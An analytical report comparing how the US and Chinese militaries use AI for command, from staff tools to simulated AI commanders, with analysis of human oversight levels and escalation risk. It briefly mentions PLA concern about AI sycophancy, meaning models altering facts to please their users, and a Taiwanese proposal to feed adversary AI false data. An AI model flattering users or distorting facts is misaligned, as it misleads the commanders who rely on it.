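# AI in Military Command in the United States and China, and the Risk of Escalation

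## What is the difference between an AI that advises a commander and an AI that commands?

A military headquarters has a commander, who makes decisions, and a staff, who help the commander decide. Headquarters in both the United States and China are starting to use artificial intelligence (AI), which can do either job. The United States has used AI mainly as staff: software sorts reports, drafts plans and trains officers while a person makes the decisions. In China, researchers at the National Defence University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, described in 2024 a "virtual commander", an AI with full authority over its own side, though only in a computer simulation. The question is whether this difference would make a possible future crisis between the two countries, for instance over Taiwan, more dangerous. Answering that requires knowing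 what a commander does that a staff does not.

### Commander and staff

The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command and control, sets out the American view. It defines command as the lawful authority an officer holds over subordinates by rank or assignment. Only a person can hold command, not a headquarters or an institution. The commander chooses a course of action (one candidate plan for carrying out a mission), issues the orders to execute it, and answers for the result. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so a general must still answer to a superior for mistakes a colonel makes with delegated powers.

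Staff officers collect reports, work out what they mean, draft and compare plans, and write the orders. Much of this is what the Army calls control, which it treats as more science than art because it relies on measurable quantities such as distances, rates of movement and consumption of supplies. Staff work also requires judgement. According to a complaint in Small Wars Journal (2025), Army staffs often give their commanders raw data when they should give them an assessment and a recommendation.

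A commander can leave much of the work of writing orders to others. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British and Indian troops in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name, but the only part he wrote himself was the intention, the short paragraph on what he meant to achieve. U.S. doctrine still reserves that paragraph for the commander.

### One decision, from report to order

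On the morning of 17 January 1991, a day after the start of the air war against Iraq, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, who commanded the U.S. VII Corps, was in the Saudi desert with a division practising its gunnery. His chief of staff, Brigadier General John Landry, radioed that fifty-five Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border and were fighting Egyptian troops, and that this might be the start of a pre-emptive strike. Colonel Johnnie Hitt, who commanded the corps's helicopter brigade, was listening. Within seconds he reported that he had alerted two battalions of Apache attack helicopters, which could respond in half an hour. Colonel Don Holder, whose cavalry regiment was closest to the reported tanks, radioed that he had already ordered a squadron to send a unit forward and make contact.

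The U.S. Army tells this story to praise subordinates who act quickly, but the story also clearly shows the difference between advising and commanding. Landry did staff work by passing on a fact and a guess at its meaning. Hitt and Holder commanded, because they ordered their own soldiers to move. Franks gives no order in the account, but he would have had to answer to his own superior if Holder's scouts had driven into an ambush.

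With a day to plan, the staff would have had far more to do. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a 1997 manual that newer ones have replaced, divides planning into seven steps: receive the mission, analyse it, develop courses of action, analyse those, compare them, obtain approval for one, and produce the order. The staff does nearly all of this work, but the commander approves the course of action.

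### A scale of delegation

Software can take over this work to different degrees. The table shows five of them, using the report of the 55 tanks as an example, and lists the phrases military writers use for a person's place in the "loop" between observing and acting at each degree.

| Degree of delegation | What the software does | What the officer does | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Marks the tanks and their heading on a map | Works out the options and chooses | In the loop |
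| Proposes options | Lists several: send scouts, launch helicopters, wait | Chooses one, or none | In the loop |
| Recommends one | Ranks the options and puts the scouts first | Approves or rejects | In the loop |
| Acts unless stopped | Sends the order to the scouts | Watches, and can cancel | On the loop |
| Decides alone | Sends the order | Has no part | Out of the loop |

A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can step in to stop it, and a person out of the loop can do neither. These categories are broad. A person is "in the loop" whether the program only displays a map or has already compared the plans and chosen one.

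COA-GPT, an experimental program at the U.S. Army's research laboratory, drafts military plans for a commander to approve. It runs on large language models, AI models trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write and plan in ordinary language. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes how a commander and staff enter the details of the mission, the program proposes a course of action within seconds, and they send it back with corrections. Once they approve a plan, the program simulates it and scores the result. Destroying an enemy force or seizing key ground adds ten points, and having a friendly unit lost or in retreat subtracts ten. Human staffs usually have time to weigh two or three courses of action, while the program can draft dozens. The commander still approves the plan, but the program drafts it and the program's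 designers decide how many points to subtract for a lost unit.

The U.S. Army already asks human subordinates, as far as they can, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless their commander forbids it. Holder was accountable to Franks for how he used his authority, but a program cannot be accountable to anybody. By the Army's own rule, the officer who let the program act would therefore keep all the responsibility.

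A system's place on the scale can change. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues for moving authority back and forth as a conflict develops. A person would approve each action when a decision commits the country or risks escalation, and would supervise on the loop when speed matters more. Annett, a research fellow at the U.S. National Defense University, adds a further position, "near the loop", in which a person keeps shaping the software's aims and thresholds. If commands worked this way, whether a system advised or commanded would depend partly on its design and partly on how a headquarters chose to use it on a given day.

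A military can also move down the table without noticing. In *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI*, Shanahan (2024), a retired U.S. Air Force general, expects AI to help most by giving people a fuller understanding of a situation before they decide, or before they approve AI agents to act on their behalf. He defines an agent as software that takes in its surroundings, makes decisions and acts towards a goal without constant human intervention. An officer who approves an agent makes one decision and hands over those that follow from it, so much of what happens next belongs in the lower rows, even though a person signed off.

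### Role and setting

The scale doesn't show whether the AI is working in a simulation, an exercise or a real operation. An AI that decides alone in a simulation kills no one, and its developers can rerun the battle. In an exercise, officers react to the software and may learn good or bad habits from it, but the orders still don't get anyone killed. Only in real operations does a wrong order have its full consequences. Combining the two roles, adviser and commander, with these three settings gives a grid of six cases.

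| | Pure simulation | Exercise with people | Real operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI as staff** | COA-GPT drafts plans for simulated battles | An AI briefs officers who are playing a wargame | Maven Smart System and other fielded U.S. tools |
| **AI as commander** | The Chinese virtual commander | An AI commands the side that officers play against | An AI orders real units into action |

The Chinese virtual commander has the commander's role, but only in a simulator, the safest setting. The Maven Smart System has a staff role in the most dangerous setting, real operations, where American headquarters use it to sort intelligence and speed up targeting. Because the two systems differ in setting as well as country, comparing them can't establish that Chinese AI commands while American AI advises. The virtual commander is evidence of what Chinese researchers wanted to try in a simulator, not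 that a Chinese general has given up command of any troops. Maven is equally poor evidence of what American laboratories try in their own simulators. A fair comparison would match simulator with simulator, and the tools in Chinese command posts with the tools in American ones.

Success in one column does not carry over to the next either. Gallitelli, an Italian army officer, objects that COA-GPT's plans assume exact knowledge of every unit's position and no friction, meaning the accidents and confusion that upset plans in war. A program can learn to produce plans that are perfect under those assumptions but fail without them. COA-GPT is an American staff tool, but the objection would apply at least as strongly to any AI commander that had fought only in simulation.

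### Autonomy in weapons is a separate matter

The rules on autonomous weapons don't settle how much an AI may decide in a headquarters. The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Designers must build such weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used. The directive expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to include a program that only drafts plans or orders.

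A force can have either kind of autonomy without the other. A warship's defensive gun can shoot down incoming missiles with nobody approving each shot, while a human captain commands the ship. An AI commander could in principle direct a force in which humans fire every weapon. "Autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and people routinely confuse it with related terms such as "agentic warfare". An update of the directive was pending when that article appeared in 2026.

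### Escalation, crisis stability and the security dilemma

To judge what either kind of AI might do in a crisis, we need three ideas from the study of war. The first is escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, defines it as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Each side judges for itself which thresholds matter, so one may see an escalation where the other does not. In 1995, for example, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a strike in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation.

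Escalation can come about in three ways:

- **Deliberate escalation** happens when a state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly, in the hope of gaining by it. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break the stalemate, and brought the United States into the war far sooner than it had expected.
- **Inadvertent escalation** happens when a state means to take an action but does not expect it to escalate the conflict. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove north through Korea, and their leaders dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China sent in the PLA, and two more years of fighting followed. Historians long took the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, as the trigger; later work in Chinese records points to the 38th parallel, much further south.
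- **Accidental escalation** starts from an event that nobody in charge intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they don't prevent inadvertent escalation, because the side that crosses a line must first learn that the line exists. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment and careful procedures. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* also allows for mixed cases, such as a state that escalates on purpose in response to a false report of an enemy attack, which bears directly on AI staff. An AI commander raises a different problem, because it could order a strike that its government never wanted. This would presumably count as accidental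 escalation, since *Dangerous Thresholds* includes under that term cases where forces misunderstand their national leaders' intent and act against their wishes.

However, wars rarely begin inadvertently, without policymakers' authorization, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out. In Korea, for example, the United Nations advance escalated the war inadvertently, but Chinese leaders deliberately chose to fight.

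Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. The political scientist Barry Posen described in the 1980s how a conventional war in Europe could destroy it. NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines as a normal part of the fighting. Soviet leaders might then see that they were losing their early warning and their means of nuclear retaliation, and feel pressed to use nuclear weapons while they still could. According to an analysis on the website Russia Matters, leaders in a crisis may also be more willing to launch missiles on apparently credible signs of an attack, and this danger can arise even when only one side believes there is a crisis.

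A security dilemma can build up over years of peace. One state takes a step for its own safety, another feels less safe and responds in kind, and both may end up worse off. Suppose a country puts long-range air defences on its coast to protect its cities. Its neighbour, whose aircraft now fly within range of those defences, buys missiles that can destroy them but can also reach the cities. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* also describes how the steps one nuclear-armed state takes to counter a rival can alarm a third.

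## What was the Chinese AI commander, and what was it built to do?

Jia Chenxing, a senior engineer at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, and two colleagues designed the virtual commander to play the top commander in simulated campaigns. They wanted the PLA to test its war plans in many computer simulations without having to find a general for each one.

Jia, Ming and Ge described the design in the Chinese journal Command Control & Simulation, and the abstract of their paper, *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (2025), sets out its purpose and main parts. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, brought the work to English-language readers in June 2024 with Stephen Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. Chen wrote that the paper had come out that May, but the journal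 printed it in its February 2025 issue, so the editors had probably put it online first.

The finer details of the design, such as a limit on the program's memory, come from the press, so they are less certain than what is in the team's own abstract. Several of them appear in Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, which looks like a lightly reworded copy of Chen's whole article.

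### Too few generals

A plan for a war over Taiwan would have to coordinate ships, aircraft, missiles and ground troops, perhaps for weeks. Planners can test it in a simulator, which moves the units and works out the result of each clash. Eventually something happens that the plan doesn't cover, and someone has to decide what to do. In a joint campaign, which combines several branches of the armed forces, that person is a very senior officer. The PLA has few such officers, according to Casawi, and they don't have time to take part in large numbers of simulations.

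Jia and colleagues describe the same gap in the software. The existing joint simulation systems could not make a commander's decisions intelligently, so it was hard to bring "man-not-in-loop" experiments, in which no person takes part, into wide use.

Planners want many runs because chance strongly affects the result of any single run. Suppose a plan would succeed 60% of the time. If officers played it through ten times, anything from three to nine successes would be unsurprising. In a thousand runs, the number of successes would usually fall between 570 and 630. Repetition reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct errors in the program. If the program makes an error in a certain kind of situation, it will repeat that error in all thousand runs, and the resulting success rate will look precise but be wrong.

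The project fits a longer Chinese effort to develop more advanced wargames (simulated conflicts for training officers or testing plans). The National Defence University leads this work for the PLA, and by 2019 one of its generals, Hu Xiaofeng, was exploring how to bring AI into wargames, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*. The PLA appears to prefer computer wargames to other kinds, partly because they are an inexpensive way to work on its commanders' weak decision-making, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*. Hsieh (謝, 2023), in *美中的科技競爭與兩用技術以「電腦兵棋」為例*, a Taiwanese comparison of American and Chinese computer wargames, adds that China has invested in them because its forces lack combat experience.

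### How the program decides

The team based its design on naturalistic decision-making (the abstract calls it "natural decision-making"), a theory of how experienced people choose under pressure. The American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed much of it in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders, who said they seldom compared options. Instead, they recognised a fire as similar to others they had fought, thought of an action that had worked before, pictured how it would go this time, and gave the order.

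The virtual commander imitates this. When something unexpected happens in the simulation, the program searches its memory for similar situations and quickly builds a plan from what it finds. According to Casawi, it looks for a satisfactory plan and does not rely on pure analysis. COA-GPT, the American planning program, can by contrast draft dozens of plans and score them.

The designers gave the program the personality of an experienced strategist who is calm, steady and quick, and who does not make impulsive decisions. Its operators can adjust this personality. The designers also limited the program's memory to imitate human forgetfulness, so it discards some of what it knows when the memory is full.

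The program was probably designed to forget because it stands in for a human commander. Planners want to know how a plan would fare under the kind of general who would actually carry it out, and a program with perfect recall could make a bad plan look good. An adjustable personality would also show them whether a plan depends on who is in charge, as it would if it succeeded under a bold commander but failed under a cautious one.

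The abstract divides the design into a thinking model, a behaviour model and a simulation model. Presumably the thinking model picks the plan, the behaviour model turns it into orders, and the simulation model connects both to the simulator. The program has the authority of a top commander, whom the team calls, in a passage Casawi quotes, "the sole core decision-making entity for the overall operation".

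### One simulated decision

As an invented illustration, suppose a simulated army has landed on an island and receives all its supplies through one harbour. On the third day enemy missiles close the harbour, and engineers need four days to reopen it. The troops ashore have three days of supplies left. The virtual commander might handle this as follows:

1. The program classifies the situation as a force ashore that has lost its main supply route.
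2. It searches its memory, which in this example holds at most 200 cases, and finds two that are similar. In the closer match, a commander waited for repairs while aircraft dropped half of what the troops needed each day. In the other, a commander sent the supply ships to an open beach and lost a tenth of them.
3. It tests the closer match against a minimum requirement, that the troops never run out. With half their needs arriving by air, they would use up half a day's stock each day and still have one day's supply left when the harbour reopened. That is good enough, so the program stops there and never works out whether the beach would have been better.
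4. It orders the simulated aircraft to fly and the engineers to start work.
5. Enemy fighters shoot down most of the aircraft, and the troops run out of supplies. The program stores this failure as a new case. Its memory is already full, so it deletes an old case, perhaps the beach landing.

The operators can restore the original memory and rerun the battle from the third day with a bolder personality that requires the attack to resume within two days. Waiting four days for the harbour no longer passes the test, so the program sends the ships to the beach. After several hundred such runs, the planners might conclude that the plan relies too heavily on one harbour.

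The example also shows a weakness of deciding by recalling past cases. A good general might think of something that neither case contains, such as a fishing port on the other side of the island, but the program can only draw on the cases it holds. Because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, many of those cases would have to come from history, exercises or earlier simulated battles. If they come mostly from simulated battles, the program is learning the simulator's assumptions about how war works.

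### A design without published results

Jia and colleagues claim in their abstract to offer a feasible way to run simulations without people. They say they produced a definition of the virtual commander's role, a framework and the three models, but they mention no battles, scores or trials against human officers. Chen goes further and says the program already commands large computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA, and is "learning and growing fast" in them. But the press accounts don't give a win rate or the number of games.

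The program was meant to imitate a person, so a win rate would be the wrong measure. A better test would give the same situations to the program and to a group of experienced generals, and check how often they made the same choices. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the virtual commander behaves like a Chinese general or only the way its designers think one would behave.

According to Chen, the program is "strictly confined to a laboratory", and China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. Chen cites no law or regulation for the ban, only the principle that the party commands the army. There is no public evidence that the PLA has moved the virtual commander into a real headquarters or let it give orders to real units. The PLA is secretive and could have done either without disclosing it, but this project is not evidence that it did.

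### The team's own comparison with the United States

The idea that Chinese AI commands while American AI assists came at least partly from the Chinese team. Casawi reports that Jia's team contrasted its program with the U.S. Army's AI, which serves only as a "commander's virtual staff", and with the U.S. Air Force's AI pilots, which have no role in the war room. Commander's Virtual Staff was a U.S. Army research programme, begun in 2016, to get commanders the right information. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* makes the same contrast without mentioning the team, so a reader would take it for the journalist's own finding.

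Researchers have an interest in presenting their work as new. Jia's team also compared a simulation program with tools meant for real operations, and the closer American counterpart is much older. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS*, a 2001 paper by Vakas, Prince and colleagues, described an automated commander for the Joint Warfare System, an American military simulation. Its Commander Model assessed the situation and selected a course of action. It used fuzzy logic, which allows a statement such as "the enemy is close" to be partly true, and looked ahead through the possible results of each choice. A separate Commander Behavior Model then biased the decision to suit a particular leadership style, based partly on Myers-Briggs personality types.

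So an American simulation was getting a commander with an adjustable personality about 23 years before the "world's first" one. American researchers had also used a branch of Klein's theory to model the decisions of senior commanders, and the U.S. military now uses AI to play a higher headquarters in training. The Chinese design may still be new in its details, such as its deliberate forgetting. Simulation researchers use the word "commander" broadly. Lei Chen (2025), for example, applies it to a model that uses images and text to make tactical decisions in simulated fights.

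### How the story grew

Some early coverage was careful. On 19 June 2024 a short item appeared under the headline *China Develops AI Commander for Military Simulations* (ForkLog, 2024), which is accurate. Other writers left out the simulation or added to the story:

- The blogger rahikirah, in *China Creates First AI Commander That Can Operate in War-like Events*, kept the computer wargames in the text but dropped them from the headline.
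- The EurAsian Times gave the program "various avatars" that mimic particular Chinese generals. In the fuller account at Casawi, the daring Peng Dehuai and the cautious Lin Biao only illustrate how much commanders differ.
- The website Leading So People Will Follow, in *Why China's New Virtual AI Commander Is Terrifying Military Experts*, told readers that the program takes in vast amounts of data from satellites and undersea sensors and plays millions of games against itself. Neither the abstract nor Chen's report supports this, and it fits badly with a design that recalls past cases from a deliberately small memory.

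Chen called the journal "Common Control & Simulation" instead of Command Control & Simulation, and the same error appears in the EurAsian Times, on Casawi and on rahikirah's blog. These writers were evidently working from Chen's article or from copies of it, so their reports count as one source.

More sober commentary can also overstate the evidence. *Inside Beijing's Virtual Commander* (Defense Tech Insights, 2025) cites Chinese doctrine and dedicated research facilities to argue that the PLA intends to make AI wargaming a core part of its planning. That is plausible and agrees with what the Jamestown Foundation described in 2019, but it concerns how the PLA prepares for a war and is little evidence of who or what would command in one.

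### Other Chinese programs that fight simulated battles

The virtual commander is one of several Chinese attempts to have software make decisions in simulated combat. The best known outside China may be War Skull, a PLA wargaming system whose second generation appeared in 2020. According to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*, it uses modular strategies to adapt to different opponents, apparently by switching between ready-made ways of fighting. The article, drawing on a Taiwanese defence institute, questions whether War Skull would carry over well to real combat, because large numbers of interacting units can produce behaviour that nobody programmed and complex battles are hard to predict. It cites no match results.

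Chang (張) takes War Skull more seriously in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in a Taiwanese naval journal. Chang argues that War Skull and another AI system, Prophet, could shorten the time the PLA needs to make decisions. Chang also warns that such systems could work out the position of forces they have not detected, which would undermine Taiwan's practice of hiding its units to preserve them. Chang therefore wants Taiwan's navy to use decoys and feed such systems false data. If War Skull can estimate where hidden forces are, it is already close to being a staff tool, because that is an intelligence officer's job.

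Other teams have used different methods. *A New Intelligent Decision-Making Method for Air-Sea Joint Operation* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by rewards for good results. Such a program looks for whatever wins in the simulator, including moves no human officer would make, so it could be a strong opponent but a poor substitute for a general.

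More recent work uses large language models. *Command-agent* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) applies them to simulating warfare and making command decisions, and *Decision technology based on large language model for wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies them to choosing moves in wargames. A language model draws on general knowledge from its training text, so it does not need a stored case for every situation. It can also produce false statements that sound confident, which is a serious fault in a program that gives orders.

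Hsieh (謝, 2021), in *From Chess to Warfighting*, argues that AI must prove itself in computer wargames before it can help with real military decisions, and that this is why both American and Chinese researchers have worked on programs that can win them. On that view, a program that commands in a simulator is a step towards software that advises a real commander. The virtual commander would be poorly suited to that job because it is designed to forget, which is of little use to an officer who wants advice. War Skull, or a program that has learned to win by trial and error, would be a more likely candidate.

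## What AI does the Chinese military give its real commanders?

The Chinese tools meant for serving officers mostly do staff work. They sort reports, identify gaps in a headquarters' information and help to draft plans, so they resemble American tools more than the virtual commander. It is hard to tell how many of them Chinese units use, because the PLA seldom announces what it has put into service.

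The evidence comes in four grades. Published research describes a design or a laboratory test. Procurement records show that a military unit asked companies to supply something, but not that the unit received it. A prototype is a working version that its makers have connected to military equipment or tried out with military users. Confirmed fielding means that serving units use the tool, according to the military itself or a witness.

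The PLA wants its tools to reach that last grade. Its goal is "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue that integrating AI into the forces is the key to that goal.

### A digital chief of staff for a battalion

The most detailed recent example is an AI agent for battalion commanders, described in a paper from the National University of Defence Technology, one of the PLA's main technical universities. A team under the research scientist Bo Huang published the paper on 12 March 2026, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The paper appeared in Command Control & Simulation, which had also published the paper on the virtual commander. The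 South China Morning Post covered it in April. Most other coverage repeats that article, so the press accounts amount to one source.

A battalion has several hundred soldiers, and its commander has a far smaller staff than a general. The agent would do some of a chief of staff's work for this commander. Its main job is to identify "critical information requirements". Digi24's Romanian report *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* describes these as the essential unknowns that determine whether a mission succeeds. The U.S. Army uses almost the same term, but in its doctrine the commander decides which questions are critical. The Chinese agent ranks the questions itself and changes the ranking as the battle develops. It combines a large language model with a battlefield map that changes over time, so it can connect a new report with older ones.

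An episode from the team's test, a simulated amphibious landing, shows how this works:

1. As the landing force moves inland, reports come in that an enemy armoured battalion is moving.
2. The agent compares the reports with military doctrine, which presumably leads it to expect reserves behind the battalion.
3. It finds no information about any reserves and marks this as a dangerous gap, because hidden forces could be waiting in ambush.
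4. It proposes sending reconnaissance units to look for them.

Brigadier General Landry did similar work in 1991 when he reported the fifty-five Iraqi tanks. A good chief of staff would also ask where the rest of the enemy was, and the Chinese team has tried to automate this step.

The accounts disagree about the fourth step. Digi24 and the Ukrainian outlet Focus write that the agent recommended sending scouts, but La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026), a Peruvian report, says it "assigned" them. Recommending scouts is staff work, whereas assigning them would mean the agent was commanding, at least in the simulation. It more likely recommended them, because La República also calls the agent a digital chief of staff, and a chief of staff advises. Some of the confusion probably comes from journalists who wanted a contest between a machine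 and human commanders.

### What the battalion test measured

The team compared the agent with five military experts. According to the Indian news site India.com, the experts had served for an average of 12 years, and each had spent more than five years researching amphibious warfare.

The first is a 43% gain in the speed of the "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the body of its article, CW Pakistan reports that the agent let the command team act 43% faster than before, which compares people who had the software with people who did not. On that reading, the test gives little evidence of how the agent would do alone, though several headlines presented the result as a victory over human commanders.

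The 43% figure is also ambiguous. If a team used to need ten minutes for one cycle, a 43% cut in time would bring that down to 5.7 minutes, while a 43% increase in speed would bring it down to about seven. La República adds that response times fell by almost half, which fits the first reading better.

The agent also recalled vital data with more than 90% accuracy while jamming disrupted communications. The press accounts don't explain how the team scored this. If it means the agent recalled nine facts out of ten, a commander who needed forty would be missing four, and one of those could be the position of the enemy's reserves.

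Neither number measures the quality of the decisions, and a battalion that moves sooner in the wrong direction is worse off. The sample was also small, and the agent's developers ran the test themselves.

The researchers acknowledge that they trained the agent for coastal operations and have not tested it in cities or mountains, Focus reports. They also acknowledge a "cold start" problem, because the agent has no baseline for a new commander with no record of past decisions. This implies that it adapts to the individual officer. It could learn which questions a commander finds useful, but also learn to leave out those the commander tends to ignore.

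In June 2026 the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission (the party body, chaired by Xi Jinping, that commands the PLA), called for action against a related danger, AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper called this a "severe threat".

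### Has a battalion received it?

Each retelling made the agent sound closer to frontline use. According to India.com, Huang's team wrote that they had integrated it into a command information platform that can support battalion-level operations. *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, apparently the South China Morning Post's article, opens by saying the military has "reportedly deployed" the agent, but its headline omits "reportedly". CW Pakistan goes further, calling the agent a tool that may be the first of its kind in frontline operations.

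The platform may still be in a laboratory, even if it can support a battalion. None of the accounts names a unit that uses the agent, and the only test they describe is a simulation. Because the agent has been integrated into the platform, it counts as a prototype, one grade below confirmed fielding.

An earlier dispute is another reason for caution about Huang's results. The South China Morning Post reported that PLA researchers had experimented on Ernie and Spark, two Chinese commercial language models, and shares of Baidu, which makes Ernie, fell sharply. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* objected that the researchers had merely typed in prompts by hand, like any other customer, and recorded the answers. It also argued that their paper did not meet basic academic standards, though it had passed peer review at Command Control & Simulation, which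 also published Huang's paper. The dispute doesn't show that Huang's results are wrong, but peer review at the journal is weak support for them.

### Aiwu and other language models for command

Aiwu is a language-model system from the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals mainly with internal security. The force answers to the Central Military Commission but is not part of the PLA, and the laboratory behind Aiwu specialises in counter-terrorism command. Aiwu is therefore evidence about Chinese military research in a broad sense, but only indirect evidence about what an army or navy commander would use in a war over Taiwan.

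In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues describe a system that plans tasks, helps officers decide and accepts other kinds of input besides typed text. They rely on a specialised collection of military texts and on prompt engineering, the careful wording of instructions to a language model. They also compare candidate models, so they probably adapted existing ones rather than training their own from scratch. Their trials tested how well the system handles different kinds of input and understands the military vocabulary of particular tasks. Those are sensible first tests, but a system can understand an order and still produce a poor plan.

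Aiwu also does more than paperwork. The team extended it to coordinate crewed and uncrewed platforms and control them by instruction. An officer who tells a drone to search a valley is still in command if Aiwu only turns the order into commands the drone can follow. But if the officer says "find the enemy" and Aiwu chooses which valley to search, the software has made part of the decision.

Three of the researchers behind Aiwu later worked on a language model for command and control that draws on a "data middle platform", a shared store that collects information from separate systems. In *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) want the model to help commanders make decisions when their data is fragmented. One of their sample questions is how many steps there usually are in reaching an operational decision. The model answers with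 a list that begins with analysing the enemy, judging the situation and drawing up a plan. An officer cadet could give the same answer, so it shows that the model has learned procedure but not whether it can apply it.

The journal received that paper in November 2024 and published it about 17 months later, in April 2026. Published research can therefore lag well behind a laboratory's current work, and may not include the newest Chinese work.

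The same laboratory had earlier surveyed military uses of large models, covering Chinese and foreign systems, in *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists "human in the loop" among its keywords, which suggests that Gao, Shen and colleagues had advisory tools in mind, although a keyword does not commit anyone to keeping a human in the loop.

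Other Chinese researchers, at Zhejiang University and an aircraft design institute in Chengdu, have built a framework whose name suggests a counterpart to the U.S. Army's COA-GPT. *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, by Zou, Ding and colleagues, describes the framework, COA-LLM, short for "Courses of Action-Large Language Models". It converts a simulated situation into text, gives the text to a general-purpose model such as GPT or DeepSeek, and translates the reply into instructions for a swarm. The model decides which task each member of the swarm takes and where it should go.

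Despite the similar names, the two programs differ in who approves the plan. COA-GPT submits its plan to a commander for correction. Zou and colleagues describe a closed loop of perception, decision and execution, so their program is closer to the AI commanders, though it too has directed only simulated forces.

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement records are better evidence of what military units want than research papers are, because the units have to commit some money. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The three researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, had a language model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves,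 checking the translations against the Chinese.

They found many requests for decision-support systems, software that informs or advises a decision-maker without having authority to decide. The requests include:

- a display of major events in China and abroad, to support analysis of the situation;
- software that would record the time, place and circumstances of certain events and predict how they will develop;
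- a tool to help operational commanders plan their response to major events;
- a system that would automatically match intelligence from several sources according to the location of a target;
- a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

The first four are staff work. An intelligence officer already keeps such a display, and a planning officer already drafts responses. The last is different because nobody can approve every turn and change of altitude for 80 aircraft. The operator would have to set the task and leave most of the details to software, which puts the request among the lower rows of the scale of delegation. But the request is for control of vehicles, and an officer could still decide where they go and why.

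Most requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found none for major weapons systems. They conclude that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes quickly. A six-month project can produce a demonstration but is unlikely to change how a whole theatre command works.

The PLA was also trying to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry. It has done so before. Kania (2025) describes how China often combined military and civilian work as it built up its command networks, which rely on nationwide optical fibre, supplemented by satellites and short-wave radio.

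The records leave out classified purchases, which presumably include the most sensitive command systems. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by military task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so the share that concerned command is unknown. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check their reading.

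*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), a Foreign Affairs article by the same three researchers, draws bolder conclusions. It says the PLA "is delivering" on its AI ambitions and gives drone swarms as an example. Requests alone can't establish that, since they record what a buyer wanted before any supplier had built it. For command tools, the records support the narrower claim that the PLA wants many kinds of AI staff and is paying for small experiments.

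Companies' displays are even weaker evidence. The state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a "Smart Digital-Enabled Command and Control System" at the Zhuhai Airshow in 2024, and Defense One reports that it gives commanders a real-time picture of the situation. Neither this exhibit nor BladeAI's simulation of a conflict over Taiwan, which is also a commercial product, shows what PLA headquarters use.

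### AI that serving units already use

The best public evidence of AI in the hands of serving troops comes from training. In October 2026 PLA Daily reporters visited a brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang, Li and Mao [张, 李 and 毛], 2026) describes a drill in which an unidentified aircraft approached the brigade's position at a height of 1,000 metres. The officer in charge judged the threat serious and ordered a unit to its highest readiness. Jamming failed, and the unit had to aim a weapon at the aircraft while a computer corrected for wind, humidity and the target's movement.

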